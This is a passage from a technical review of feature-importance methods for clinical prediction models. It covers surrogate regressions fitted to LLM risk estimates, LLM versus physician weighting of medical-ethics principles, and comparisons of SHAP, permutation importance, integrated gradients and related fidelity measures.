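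Giving each condition to half the patients also affects the ranking. Han and colleagues argue that these proportions should not influence the coefficients in a large enough sample, but they can when there are interactions, and standardised coefficients depend on them even without interactions. For GPT-4, kidney disease has a standardised coefficient of 6.2 among the simulated patients, compared with 3.1 for male sex. With UK Biobank's 1% prevalence of kidney disease, its coefficient falls to 1.2, which ranks it below male sex.

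The surrogate also works badly for healthy people, who are rare in the simulation. GPT-4's surrogate predicts a ten-year risk of about −7% for a 45-year-old woman who has never smoked, has none of the listed conditions, and has a blood pressure of 120/75 and otherwise normal measurements. A logistic regression fitted to the same answers could not produce a negative risk.

### The ranking depends on what else the prompt mentions

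Han and colleagues repeated the GPT-4 experiment with shorter lists of risk factors. When they cut the list from 20 factors to the eight used by a standard American risk calculator, the coefficient for diabetes fell from 14.6 points to 10.8, and the coefficient for male sex rose from 6.2 to 13.5, making it the larger of the two. The coefficient for current smoking rose from 5.4 to 9.0.

When inputs are independent, removing some of them from a regression leaves the other coefficients almost unchanged, so the differences must come from GPT-4's answers to the shorter descriptions. One possible explanation is that GPT-4 imitates the calculator when a prompt contains exactly the calculator's inputs. The coefficients' signs are similar across the different lists but their order is not, although Han and colleagues describe the trends as similar.

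A feature ranking for a language model should therefore come with the prompt that produced it. The coefficients' labels can also mislead. Han and colleagues label one coefficient "anti-hypertensive treatment", but the corresponding wording in their published prompt is only "with hypertension" or "without hypertension".

### Good prediction is not fidelity

The supplement reports an R² between 0.683 and 0.876 for the three cardiovascular surrogates. GPT-4's R² was at least 0.816 for every list of inputs. For the other outcomes, R² ranged from 0.801 to 0.876 for stroke, 0.840 to 0.957 for kidney function and 0.721 to 0.979 for lung function.

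A rough calculation from the widths of the published confidence intervals puts the typical error on a single answer at about 6 percentage points for GPT-4, 5 for Claude and 7 for Gemini. These errors are large compared with the 7.5% risk at which American guidelines start to recommend statins for many people.

Han and colleagues focus more on how well the surrogates predict real events. They applied them to 357,113 people in UK Biobank, of whom 22,866 had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. They measured performance with the C-index, which extends AUC to follow-up data by checking whether people who have an event sooner receive higher predicted risks. The surrogates of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini scored 0.736, 0.740 and 0.732, compared with 0.727 for the American calculator and 0.720 for the older Framingham score.

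Much of this small advantage came from having more inputs. With only the calculator's eight inputs, the GPT-4 surrogate had a C-index of 0.724, slightly below the calculator's.

Han and colleagues confuse accuracy with fidelity when they argue that a surrogate with poor predictions would be a failed approximation. The three surrogates have nearly equal C-indices, although their coefficients for diabetes differ by a factor of three and their average predicted risks range from 7.9% to 13.7%. The C-index barely distinguishes these surrogates, so it can't show that each one matches its own language model. A direct test would have been to ask the language models about realistic patients and compare their answers with the surrogates' predictions.

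Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, found a similar problem in diabetes care. They asked five commercial models to compare simulated records of blood sugar control. Newer models agreed more closely overall with an expert-designed index, but some still weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the index.

### Ten answers about the same patient

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Han and colleagues set the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to its minimum of zero. Their examples still include estimates of 14.1%, 8.2% and 5.2% for the same woman's stroke risk.

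Repeated answers affect both R² and the confidence intervals. If a tenth of the variation in the answers is random differences between repeats, no formula based on the patient's risk factors can have an R² above 0.9. A surrogate with an R² of 0.683 for single answers would then have an R² of about 0.76 for each patient's average answer. The researchers collected ten answers per patient, so they had the data to measure this random variation.

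The intervals are probably too narrow, because ten answers about one patient contain less information than one answer about each of ten patients. The same problem occurs when a table has several weekly rows per patient. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) fits logistic regressions to repeated answers and accounts for this by grouping all answers to the same item when it calculates intervals.

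If the errors for the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the correct intervals for Han and colleagues' coefficients would be about 2.3 times as wide as the published ones. GPT-4's waist-hip coefficient would then be indistinguishable from zero. So would Gemini's negative coefficient for uric acid, which the researchers report as contradicting medical knowledge. The large coefficients, such as those for diabetes, would still be distinguishable from zero.

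Asking about more patients is also a better use of the budget than repeating questions. Let N be the total number of answers and m the number per patient. Let σ²_fit be the variance of the surrogate's error in a patient's average answer, and σ²_rep the variance between repeats. The variance of a coefficient is then proportional to

$$\frac{m\,\sigma^2_{\text{fit}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rep}}}{N}$$

For a fixed N, this is smallest when m = 1. One answer about each of 200,000 patients would give more precise coefficients than ten answers about each of 20,000. A few repeats on a small subset are enough to estimate σ²_rep.

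The sampling temperature also affects the answers. Raising it from 0 to 1 barely changed the C-index of GPT-4's surrogate but increased its average predicted risk in UK Biobank from 13.7% to 15.1%. Han and colleagues chose 0 partly because it gave slightly better predictions of real events. An analyst explaining a model in clinical use should use the clinic's temperature setting.

### Weighing the principles of medical ethics

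*What Does the AI Doctor Value?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) fits logistic regressions to treatment decisions made by language models and by physicians. The method, VALUEPRISM, uses 50 invented cases, each with two defensible recommendations, such as holding a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharging them. Labels record how each recommendation affects four principles: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (treating people fairly).

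A recommendation scores +1 on a principle if it promotes it, −1 if it violates it and 0 otherwise. For case i, Δ is the first recommendation's score minus the second's, and p is the share of answers that choose the first. The regression is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} = w_A\Delta_{iA} + w_B\Delta_{iB} + w_N\Delta_{iN} + w_J\Delta_{iJ}$$

The regression needs no intercept because the researchers randomised the order of the recommendations. In January 2026 they gave each case to 12 language models ten times, showing them its text but not the labels. Twenty-five American physicians answered each case once. The researchers then converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%, some of which are below.

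| Decision-maker | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, votes pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |

Converting the weights to shares makes moderate differences look large, because the conversion divides each weight by 0.262 and exponentiates the result. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy, but the weights differ by only 0.63 on the log-odds scale. If one recommendation promotes beneficence and violates autonomy, the other does the reverse, and the remaining principles don't apply, the regression predicts that GPT-5.2 will choose the first about 78% of the time.

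On 80% of the cases, GPT-5.2 gave the same recommendation in at least nine of ten runs. The regression therefore describes a tendency across many cases and leaves out much of what determines the decision in any one case.

The evidence that the regression fits is indirect. A statistical test rejected equal weights for 10 of the 12 models and 11 of the 25 physicians. But the test treats a model's ten answers to a case as independent, although they were usually identical, so it overstates the evidence against equal weights for the models. Chandak and colleagues also simulated 500 decision-makers with known priorities and recovered those priorities accurately, but the simulated decision-makers followed the regression's own formula, so the simulation can't show whether real models do.

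A more direct check is to use the regression to predict choices on cases left out of the fit. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) fits a similar regression to repeated choices and applies it to separate test prompts, but still treats the result as a working reconstruction of the model's decisions, not as the ground truth.

### What the 25 physicians add

A weight of 6% for autonomy is hard to interpret on its own, so the physicians' weights serve as a reference, much as an outcome regression does for an ordinary surrogate. Individual physicians' weights for autonomy ranged from 17% to 81%, so a model can differ from the pooled figure and still resemble some physicians. Eight of the 12 models were within the range that covers 95% of the variation among physicians. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight below 13%.

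Comparing models by their distance from the physicians is more reliable than ranking the principles for any one model. When other physicians relabelled the cases and the researchers refitted the regressions, only 2 of the 12 models kept the same order of the four principles, and only 6 kept the same top principle. The order of the models by distance changed much less, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.79. Errors in the labels affect the regressions for models and physicians alike, which probably explains part of this stability.

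The physicians' weights are an uncertain reference, partly because the physicians were unpaid volunteers recruited mainly through academic hospitals. Pooling votes from people with different priorities also tends to pull the weights towards zero. A hierarchical model that allowed for differences between physicians raised the share for autonomy from 43.7% to 55.8%. Under this model, the same four language models fell outside the physicians' range with a probability above 97%, and four more with a probability above 85%.

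### Changes in wording and model version

A language model's answer depends on the patient, the wording of the prompt and chance. Repeating the same prompt averages out only chance, so the fitted weights still depend on that wording. Chandak and colleagues tested three models with paraphrased cases. On average, fewer than 9% of answers differed from the model's usual choice, compared with 3% when the original text was repeated. Reversing the meaning of a phrase, for example so that a patient refused a treatment instead of wanting it, raised the figure to 23%. The choices were fairly robust to wording, but they usually stayed the same even when a relevant phrase's meaning was reversed.

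Han and colleagues say that their approach depends little on how the prompt is phrased, but testing this would require paraphrasing the prompt. An analyst could write several versions, assign them to patients at random, and check whether the coefficients differ between versions. This would need no additional queries if the model still answered only once per patient.

Each new version of a model needs its own regression fit. Chandak and colleagues repeated their experiment in July 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, a successor to GPT-5.2. The share for autonomy rose from 6% to 12%, and the share for justice fell from 14% to 6%. The usual recommendation changed in 6 of the 50 cases. The new model's distance from the physicians was just within the range that GPT-5.2 had exceeded.

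## Comparisons with importance measured on the black box itself

Several methods rank inputs without fitting a second model to the predictions. Some change the black box's inputs and record how its output changes, and others use the gradients or weights inside a network. These methods avoid the loss of fidelity of a surrogate, but they need more access to the black box, and many of them test it on combinations of input values that no patient could have.

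### Permutation importance

Permutation importance is the drop in accuracy when an analyst shuffles one input's values among the patients and reruns the black box. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, express it as a ratio called model reliance:

$$\text{MR}_j = \frac{\text{average loss with input } j \text{ shuffled}}{\text{average loss with the real values}}$$

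The loss measures error against recorded outcomes, for example as the squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome. A ratio of 1 means the black box predicts just as well without the information in that input, and a ratio of 2 means its error doubles. Many programs instead report the difference between the two losses, which ranks the inputs in the same order.

*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) proves that shuffling an input of a least-squares linear regression raises the squared error, on average, by twice the square of that input's standardised coefficient. Permutation importance and the size of the standardised coefficient therefore rank a linear model's inputs in the same order. When a surrogate's ranking differs from the black box's permutation ranking, the cause may be a curved effect or an interaction in the black box, the scale on which the analyst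 measures the black box's output, or the surrogate's poor fidelity.

### SHAP and SAGE

A SHAP value is an input's share of one patient's prediction. Let F be the set of all k inputs, and let f_S(x) be the black box's average prediction when the inputs in the set S have this patient's values and the others vary as they do among other patients. The SHAP value of input j is

$$\phi_j(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(k-|S|-1)!}{k!}\left[f_{S\cup\{j\}}(x) - f_S(x)\right]$$

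A patient's SHAP value for input j, φⱼ, is the average change in the prediction when input j is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time. A patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. The usual global score for input j is the mean absolute SHAP value, which is |φⱼ| averaged over all patients. It requires no recorded outcomes, so it measures how much an input changes the predictions, whether or not it makes them more accurate.

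SAGE applies the same formula to accuracy. It replaces f_S(x) with

$$v(S) = -\,\text{average loss of } f_S \text{ against recorded outcomes}$$

*iSAGE* (2023) explains that SAGE values add up to the improvement in loss over predicting the average for everyone. The original paper, *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), shows that they are also the coefficients of a weighted linear regression. Each row of that regression is a set of inputs, and the row's target is how well the black box predicts with only that set.

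A high global Shapley score does not guarantee that an input belongs in a smaller model, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites published counterexamples. This limitation applies to the atrial-fibrillation formula of Lan and colleagues, who chose its ten inputs by their SHAP scores.

### Integrated gradients and attention

Integrated gradients requires a model whose output changes smoothly enough to have gradients, and access to them. The analyst picks a baseline patient x⁰, often one with every input at zero, and moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real patient x, adding up the effect of each input along the way:

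$$\text{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x_j^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\left(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\right)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

The values add up to f(x) − f(x⁰), and averaging their absolute size over patients gives a global score. This score depends on the baseline x⁰. With standardised inputs, a baseline of zero represents an average patient, but for a yes/no input coded 0 and 1, it represents a patient without the condition.

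Attention weights exist only in networks with attention layers, such as transformers. When such a network processes item i of a patient's record, it computes a score sᵢⱼ for every item j and converts the scores to weights that add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}$$

An attention weight shows how much of item j the layer mixes into its summary of item i. Later layers may discard that information, so a large weight doesn't prove that the item affected the prediction. Gradient-weighted attention deals with this by multiplying the weights by the gradient of the prediction. An analyst can average either version over patients to get a score for each kind of item.

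| Measure | What it measures | Access to the black box | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | accuracy lost when an input is shuffled | reruns with altered inputs | yes |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | how far an input moves predictions | reruns with altered inputs | no |
| SAGE | an input's share of the accuracy | reruns with altered inputs | yes |
| Integrated gradients | change in output between a baseline and the patient | gradients | no |
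| Attention | weight on each item in the record | internal weights, and gradients for the weighted version | no |
| Surrogate coefficient | an input's effect in an additive approximation | one prediction per patient | no |

### Two correct rankings of the same inputs

Suppose a black box predicts a risk of 5%, plus 10 percentage points if the patient has diabetes and 40 points if the patient has sepsis. Half the patients have diabetes, 5% have sepsis, and the two conditions occur independently. The predicted risks are all correct.

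The SHAP value for diabetes is +5 points for patients who have it and −5 for those who don't, so its mean absolute value is 5. For sepsis it is +38 points for one patient in 20 and −2 for the rest, so the mean absolute value is 3.8 and diabetes ranks first.

Shuffling diabetes gives half the patients the wrong value and shifts their predictions by 10 percentage points, so the mean squared error rises by 0.5 × 0.1², or 0.005. Shuffling sepsis gives only 9.5% of patients the wrong value but shifts their predictions by 40 percentage points, so the error rises by 0.095 × 0.4², or about 0.015, which ranks sepsis first.

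| Measure | Diabetes | Sepsis | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value, in points | 5.0 | 3.8 | diabetes |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.0050 | 0.0152 | sepsis |
| SAGE, with squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0076 | sepsis |
| Standardised coefficient of a soft-label surrogate | 0.54 | 0.50 | diabetes |

Squaring gives extra weight to the few large shifts that sepsis causes, while the mean absolute SHAP value gives a 40-point shift the same weight as four 10-point shifts. The surrogate has an R² of 0.96, but its results still differ from the permutation results. It works in log-odds, where the step from 5% to 45% is only 2.3 times as large as the step from 5% to 15%. A hospital deciding which input to record most carefully would want the permutation ranking, because a mistake about sepsis reduces accuracy more. SHAP would be better for someone asking what usually separates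 one patient's predicted risk from another's.

Disagreement between methods is therefore not evidence that one has failed, and it is common in practice. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites tests on four real datasets in which LIME, integrated gradients and KernelSHAP (a version of SHAP that needs only the model's outputs) frequently contradicted one another.

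### Correlated inputs and impossible patients

Shuffling an input breaks its links to all the others. Suppose 5% of patients have severe kidney disease, and 3% of all patients are on dialysis, all of whom have it. The black box correctly predicts a 20% risk for patients with severe kidney disease and 5% for everyone else, so dialysis makes no difference to any real patient's prediction. But its training data contained no dialysis patients with healthy kidneys, and for such a patient it happens to predict a 90% risk.

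Shuffling the dialysis column leaves 2.85% of all patients recorded as on dialysis without kidney disease, and the squared error rises by 0.021. Shuffling kidney disease raises it by only 0.015. Dialysis therefore ranks first because of records that match no real patient. An unpenalised surrogate fitted to the real patients gives kidney disease a coefficient of 1.56 and dialysis a coefficient of zero. The permutation result would matter only if such records could reach the black box, for example through data-entry errors.

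Fisher and colleagues propose a conditional version that shuffles an input only among patients who have the same values for all the other inputs. In this example, the score for dialysis falls to zero and the score for kidney disease falls to 0.0009. Exact matches are rare when there are many inputs or continuous ones, so they suggest predicting the input from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. This works if the distribution of those errors doesn't depend on the other inputs.

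Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, also recommend conditional shuffling. Their other proposals include replacing a column with a synthetic copy that keeps its correlations with the other inputs, and restricting plots that track how the output changes over small steps in an input.

Conditional scores measure only what an input adds to the others. If a table contains both creatinine and a filtration rate calculated from it, each may score close to zero even if the black box depends heavily on kidney function. Shuffling the two together remedies this, as it does for the receptor variables of Yang and Hu.

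SHAP has the same problem in two forms. The common version fills in the unrevealed inputs from other patients, ignoring the revealed ones, which creates impossible patients. The conditional version fills them in realistically but assigns importance to inputs that the black box does not use. In the earlier example, the black box's log-odds equal x₁, and the unused input x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. If both inputs follow a normal distribution, the mean absolute conditional SHAP values are 0.50 for x₁ and 0.36 for x₂. An unpenalised surrogate would assign x₂ an importance of exactly zero.

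*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) states that SAGE can also credit unused inputs in this way, and that it gives most inputs some importance, which makes its lists unmanageably long. Integrated gradients computes gradients at artificial patients between the baseline and the real patient, and these may be as unrealistic as the shuffled ones.

### A benchmark on hospital records

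The largest of these clinical comparisons is *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It covers three prediction tasks on MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records: death (137,778 patients), length of stay (220,853 samples) and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes (179,945 samples). For each task, Fan, Wu and colleagues trained a recurrent network called StageNet, a version of StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer. Six of the nine combinations of model and task therefore included attention.

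Fan and colleagues scored each method on about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task with two measures. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted probability falls after deleting the parts of a record that the method marks as important, and sufficiency is how far it falls after deleting the parts marked as unimportant. A good method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, so they combined the two as comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency). They also included a baseline that marked parts of the record at random.

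| Method | Beat the random baseline | Beat integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 9 of 9 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| GIM, a gradient method designed for language models | 7 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT, a faster relative of integrated gradients | 6 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |

Fan and colleagues call LIME, DeepLIFT and GIM unreliable because each sometimes did worse than marking the record at random. All three cases where DeepLIFT did worse than random involved models with attention. Adding attention to StageNet lowered its AUC for death only slightly, from 0.958 to 0.944, so they suggest this to make such models easier to explain.

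They estimate that explaining all 137,778 patients in the mortality task would take 300 hours with KernelSHAP and 64 with LIME, and judge both infeasible at that scale. Integrated gradients was 36% faster than LIME, and gradient-weighted attention about 15 times faster again. But a global ranking does not need every patient. At KernelSHAP's rate of about eight seconds per patient, a random sample of 2,000 would take between four and five hours. The time estimates are therefore a stronger argument against using KernelSHAP for every patient than against using it for a ranking.

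The benchmark is only indirect evidence about rankings because it scores explanations of single patients. A method's errors for individual patients could cancel out in an average, or they could all point the same way. Deleting parts of a record also produces records unlike those in the models' training data, so the scores partly depend on the models' outputs for such records.

### Other comparisons on clinical models

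*A Reproducible Post-Valve-Replacement EHR Cohort for Comparative AI Studies* (Blattmann, Katalinic and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of how important each input was for predicting which of 3,890 heart-valve patients would return to intensive care. One was φₖ, which measures the correlation between a single input and the outcome and needs no model. The others were SHAP for boosted trees trained on counts of events, and integrated gradients for a transformer that read the events in order. The table shows each category's share of the total importance.

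| Inputs | φₖ | SHAP, boosted trees | Integrated gradients, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | 19% | 74% | 50% |
| Procedures | 38% | 12% | 24% |
| Earlier diagnoses | 27% | 1% | 9% |
| Medication | 14% | 13% | 12% |
| Physiological monitoring | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| Demographics | 0% | 1% | 1% |

In Blattmann and colleagues' figures, procedures have the largest total share under φₖ, although the paper reports that laboratory tests come first under all three measures. This is partly because the full dataset has 1,650 kinds of procedure and only 72 laboratory measurements, so many small correlations add up. The transformer's ranking also depends on whether scores are totaled or averaged. By average score per input, demographics come first, ahead of laboratory tests.

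They suggest that monitoring gets some weight in the transformer and almost none in the trees because its value lies in trends over time, which the counts don't capture. That is plausible, but the two columns differ in model, inputs and method, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from the method.

Butner, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *Hybridizing mechanistic mathematical modeling with deep learning methods*, applied several importance methods to one network that predicted survival after cancer immunotherapy, using data from 93 patients. A measure of immune response to the tumour ranked higher by permutation importance than by integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or SHAP. Lymphocyte count was among the top inputs by permutation but had low importance by the gradient methods. These differences are consistent with the distinction between how much an input changes predictions and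 how much it improves them. They could also be due to chance, because the permutation scores came from a test set of only 19 patients. One gradient method gave different results from the others, which Butner and colleagues attribute partly to its use of a baseline drawn from the training patients instead of a baseline of zero.

Even the same method can rank inputs differently if the analyst codes them differently. *From Continuous Predictors to Clinical Thresholds* (2026) compared stroke outcome models that used measured values with ones that used guideline categories. In three groups of patients, the two versions shared eight, ten and seven of their top ten inputs by mean absolute SHAP value. After categorisation, blood glucose dropped out of the top ranks, while diabetes and high blood lipids became more prominent.

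An earlier study, *Early detection of heart failure using in-patient longitudinal electronic health records* (Drozdov, Szubert et al., 2024), trained a transformer to predict a first hospital admission for heart failure three years ahead. It compressed one of the transformer's last internal layers to two numbers per patient and used regression to calculate how much of the variation in those numbers each input explained. Age explained the most (R² = 0.198), followed by the clinical specialty of earlier admissions (0.134). Blood tests had values between 0 and 0.008, even though they included NT-proBNP, a standard marker of heart failure.

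This ranking is hard to interpret as a measure of what drives the predictions. Drozdov and colleagues matched patients with and without heart failure by age, so age alone could not have helped the transformer tell them apart. A network can represent a patient's age internally without predicting a higher risk for older patients. Fitting a surrogate to the predicted risks, with all the inputs together, would have tested this more directly.

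### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can be no better than guessing at certain questions about a single patient, such as whether a small rise in creatinine would raise or lower the patient's predicted risk. The theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the patient's prediction minus the average prediction over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own function.

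The trouble with completeness is visible in a model with one input, where the SHAP value must equal the prediction minus the average prediction. A patient whose predicted risk is average therefore gets a SHAP value of zero, even if a small change in the input would raise that risk steeply.

The proof generalises this idea. Whatever the black box does near the patient, another model can do the same there and behave differently far away, in just the way needed to produce any chosen SHAP value. A rule that uses the SHAP value to choose between two kinds of local behaviour then satisfies

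$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

in the worst case over the possible models, and a coin toss already achieves 1. The theorem assumes that the input is continuous or takes many values, that the baseline includes values outside the patient's neighbourhood, and that the class of models is rich enough to contain these counterexamples. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the last condition. Linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe them correctly.

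Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets, because a worst-case result might not matter for models trained in practice. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance at identifying the direction of an input's effect and whether the prediction was sensitive to that input. Simple gradients and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images. They recommend testing the black box directly by changing the input and rerunning the model.

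The theorem doesn't show that a mean absolute SHAP value is meaningless, because averaging over a population addresses a different question. It also doesn't favor surrogates, because a logistic regression applies the same coefficient for a feature to every patient and can easily get the direction of that feature's effect wrong for a particular patient.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove a result about global rankings. They consider three properties:

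- A ranking is faithful if it orders the inputs as the model's own importance scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same when the developers retrain the model.
- It is complete if it never declares a tie.

Suppose two correlated inputs, such as creatinine and urea, are interchangeable enough that one training run produces a model that relies more on creatinine and another produces a model that relies more on urea. A complete ranking must rank one above the other, say creatinine above urea. A stable ranking keeps that order for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on urea. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful.

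How much this matters in practice depends on how often retraining reverses the order. Caraker and colleagues found a reversal rate of 48% on a breast-cancer dataset, and instability in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging the scores of at least 25 retrained models brought reversals below 1%, but produced ties between interchangeable inputs. They also derived a formula for how unequally boosted trees divide their splits between two correlated inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3 to 1, but the measured ratios ranged from 1.3 to 1 up to 2.5 to 1, depending on tree depth.

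Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP-based audits for discrimination are unreliable when inputs are correlated. This holds for conclusions about a training procedure, but a hospital usually audits one fixed black box. A ranking can be faithful and complete for that model, and it only has to be redone after each retraining.

### Importance across equally accurate models

Model class reliance, introduced by Fisher and colleagues, replaces a single score with a range. The analyst chooses a class of models, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and collects the set R of all models in the class whose loss is at most ε above the reference model's. The range for input j is

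$$\left[\min_{f \in R} \text{MR}_j(f),\; \max_{f \in R} \text{MR}_j(f)\right]$$

If the lower end of the range is well above 1, every accurate model in the class relies on the input, whereas a lower end of 1 means that at least one accurate model does not.

Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, the reoffending score that Tan and colleagues also studied. They considered a flexible class of models that predict the score, so every model in the set is a surrogate. The data covered 3,373 defendants in Florida, and the tolerance was 10% of the loss.

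Shuffling race and sex together multiplied the loss by between 1.00 and 1.56. For age, previous offences and whether the charge was a felony, the range was 1.77 to 3.61. Race and sex therefore have at most a modest role, and the other three inputs matter more. This conclusion assumes that at least one model in the set relies on each group of inputs as much as COMPAS does, including through related information missing from the data.

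The same idea can be used to check a surrogate regression. Suppose again that the black box uses x₁ but not x₂, and that the two inputs have a correlation of 0.99. If the analyst accepts any linear surrogate with an R² of at least 0.99 on log-odds, the coefficient of x₂ can be anywhere between −0.71 and 0.71, and that of x₁ anywhere between 0.29 and 1.71. The analyst could publish these ranges beside the ranking. Such ranges are easy to calculate for linear models, but computing them for neural networks was still an open problem when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

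### When to fit a surrogate instead

A surrogate is the better choice when an analyst has patient data and predictions but can't rerun the black box, which rules out all the other methods in this section. It is also useful when the black box's input has no natural columns to shuffle, such as the graph in the cancer network of Huang and colleagues. Because the surrogate is fitted on real patients, impossible combinations of feature values don't affect the ranking. The coefficients also have signs, and the analyst can compare them directly with those of an outcome regression.

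Measuring importance directly on the black box is usually better if the analyst can rerun it on a table of inputs, especially when the surrogate's fidelity is low. In the earlier example with log-odds of −2 − A + B + 2AB and each input present in half the patients, the surrogate gave A a coefficient of zero. Shuffling A changes the black box's log-odds by 1 in half the patients, and A's mean absolute SHAP value is 0.25, compared with 1 for B. Either method would show that the black box uses A, and because the two inputs are independent, neither requires impossible combinations of inputs.

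## Controlled experiments on fidelity and planted flaws

Clinical studies can't show whether a ranking is right, because nobody knows in advance what the black box relies on. Controlled experiments help. In some, researchers vary the data or the patients used for evaluation and measure how fidelity changes. In others, they plant known flaws in a model and test whether an explanation or audit reveals them.

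### A faithful surrogate that predicted costs badly

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, proposes a linearity score for networks that predict a number. If f is the network and g is the linear regression that best reproduces its predictions, the score is

$$\lambda(f) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

The linearity score is the usual R² for fidelity, treated as a property of the network. A low score means that no set of linear coefficients can describe the network well. In a check with a single input x and an outcome of x·sin(x) plus noise, the network predicted the outcome with an R² of 0.98, but its linearity score was about zero.

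Eshbaugh then trained a network to predict people's medical insurance costs. Its linearity score was 0.92, so the surrogate matched it closely, but the surrogate was the worst of three models at predicting the costs themselves:

| Model | R² against actual costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear regression trained on costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate trained on the network's predictions | 0.67 |

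The gap between the two regressions is surprisingly large. They should coincide if the network's errors average zero and are uncorrelated with every input, and training pushes a network towards that condition.

If both regressions used the same inputs and unpenalised least squares, and Eshbaugh fitted and scored them on the same people, the regression trained on costs is the best possible linear predictor. In that case, the surrogate's shortfall of 0.11 equals the mean squared difference between the two regressions' predictions, as a share of the variance in costs. It is also the part of the network's squared error that a linear correction could remove. The network's total error is 0.13 on this scale, so the correction would remove about 85% of it and raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98. A well-trained network would be unlikely to have so much error that a linear correction could remove.

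The two regressions therefore probably differed in something besides the training target, such as the people, the scaling or a penalty. Otherwise, the network must have had large errors that varied with its inputs or went mostly in one direction. Eshbaugh does not report how the cost data were split or scaled, so it is hard to tell which. It is also unclear whether the ranking of inputs changed. If the surrogate's predictions were all too high by a third of a standard deviation, its R² would fall by 0.11 while every coefficient except the intercept stayed the same. Reporting both sets of coefficients would have shown whether the ranking changed.

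A second experiment, on California house prices, better supports Eshbaugh's broader point that fidelity and accuracy are different. The network was trained only on the middle 80% of the income range. Its linearity score was about 0.65 both in that range and in the top tenth of incomes, which was not in the training data. In the middle range, the network's typical error was 0.52, and the surrogate's was 0.20 larger. In the top tenth, the network's error rose to 0.93, and the surrogate's was 0.09 smaller. Fidelity stayed the same while the network became much less accurate. Similarly, if a hospital applies a black box to sicker patients than those it was trained on, the surrogate could still match the black box well even though the black box's predictions have become worse.

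### How the evaluation sample changes the score

Burger measures fidelity relative to a simple reference predictor r, such as one that gives everyone the same risk. The result, called target-model skill, is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared difference between surrogate and black box}}{\text{mean squared difference between } r \text{ and black box}}$$

A skill of 1 means the surrogate agrees exactly with the black box, 0 means it does only as well as the reference, and a negative value means it does worse. If the reference is the black box's average prediction over the evaluation sample, skill equals R².

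The experiment used artificial data and 50 logistic surrogates, each fitted around one point. Their mean skill was 0.74 over the point's whole neighbourhood but only 0.26 close to the point, where little of the evaluation sample lay. At the points themselves, the surrogates were off by an average of 19 percentage points.

These were local surrogates, so the figures say little about how well one regression would fit a whole hospital. But the averaging works in the same way for a global surrogate. Suppose a surrogate matches the black box well on general wards and badly in intensive care, and the reference predictor stays the same throughout:

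| Evaluation patients | Surrogate's mean squared difference | Reference's mean squared difference | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| General wards | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.90 |
| Intensive care | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 95% wards, 5% intensive care | 0.0025 | 0.0115 | 0.79 |
| Half and half | 0.0155 | 0.025 | 0.38 |

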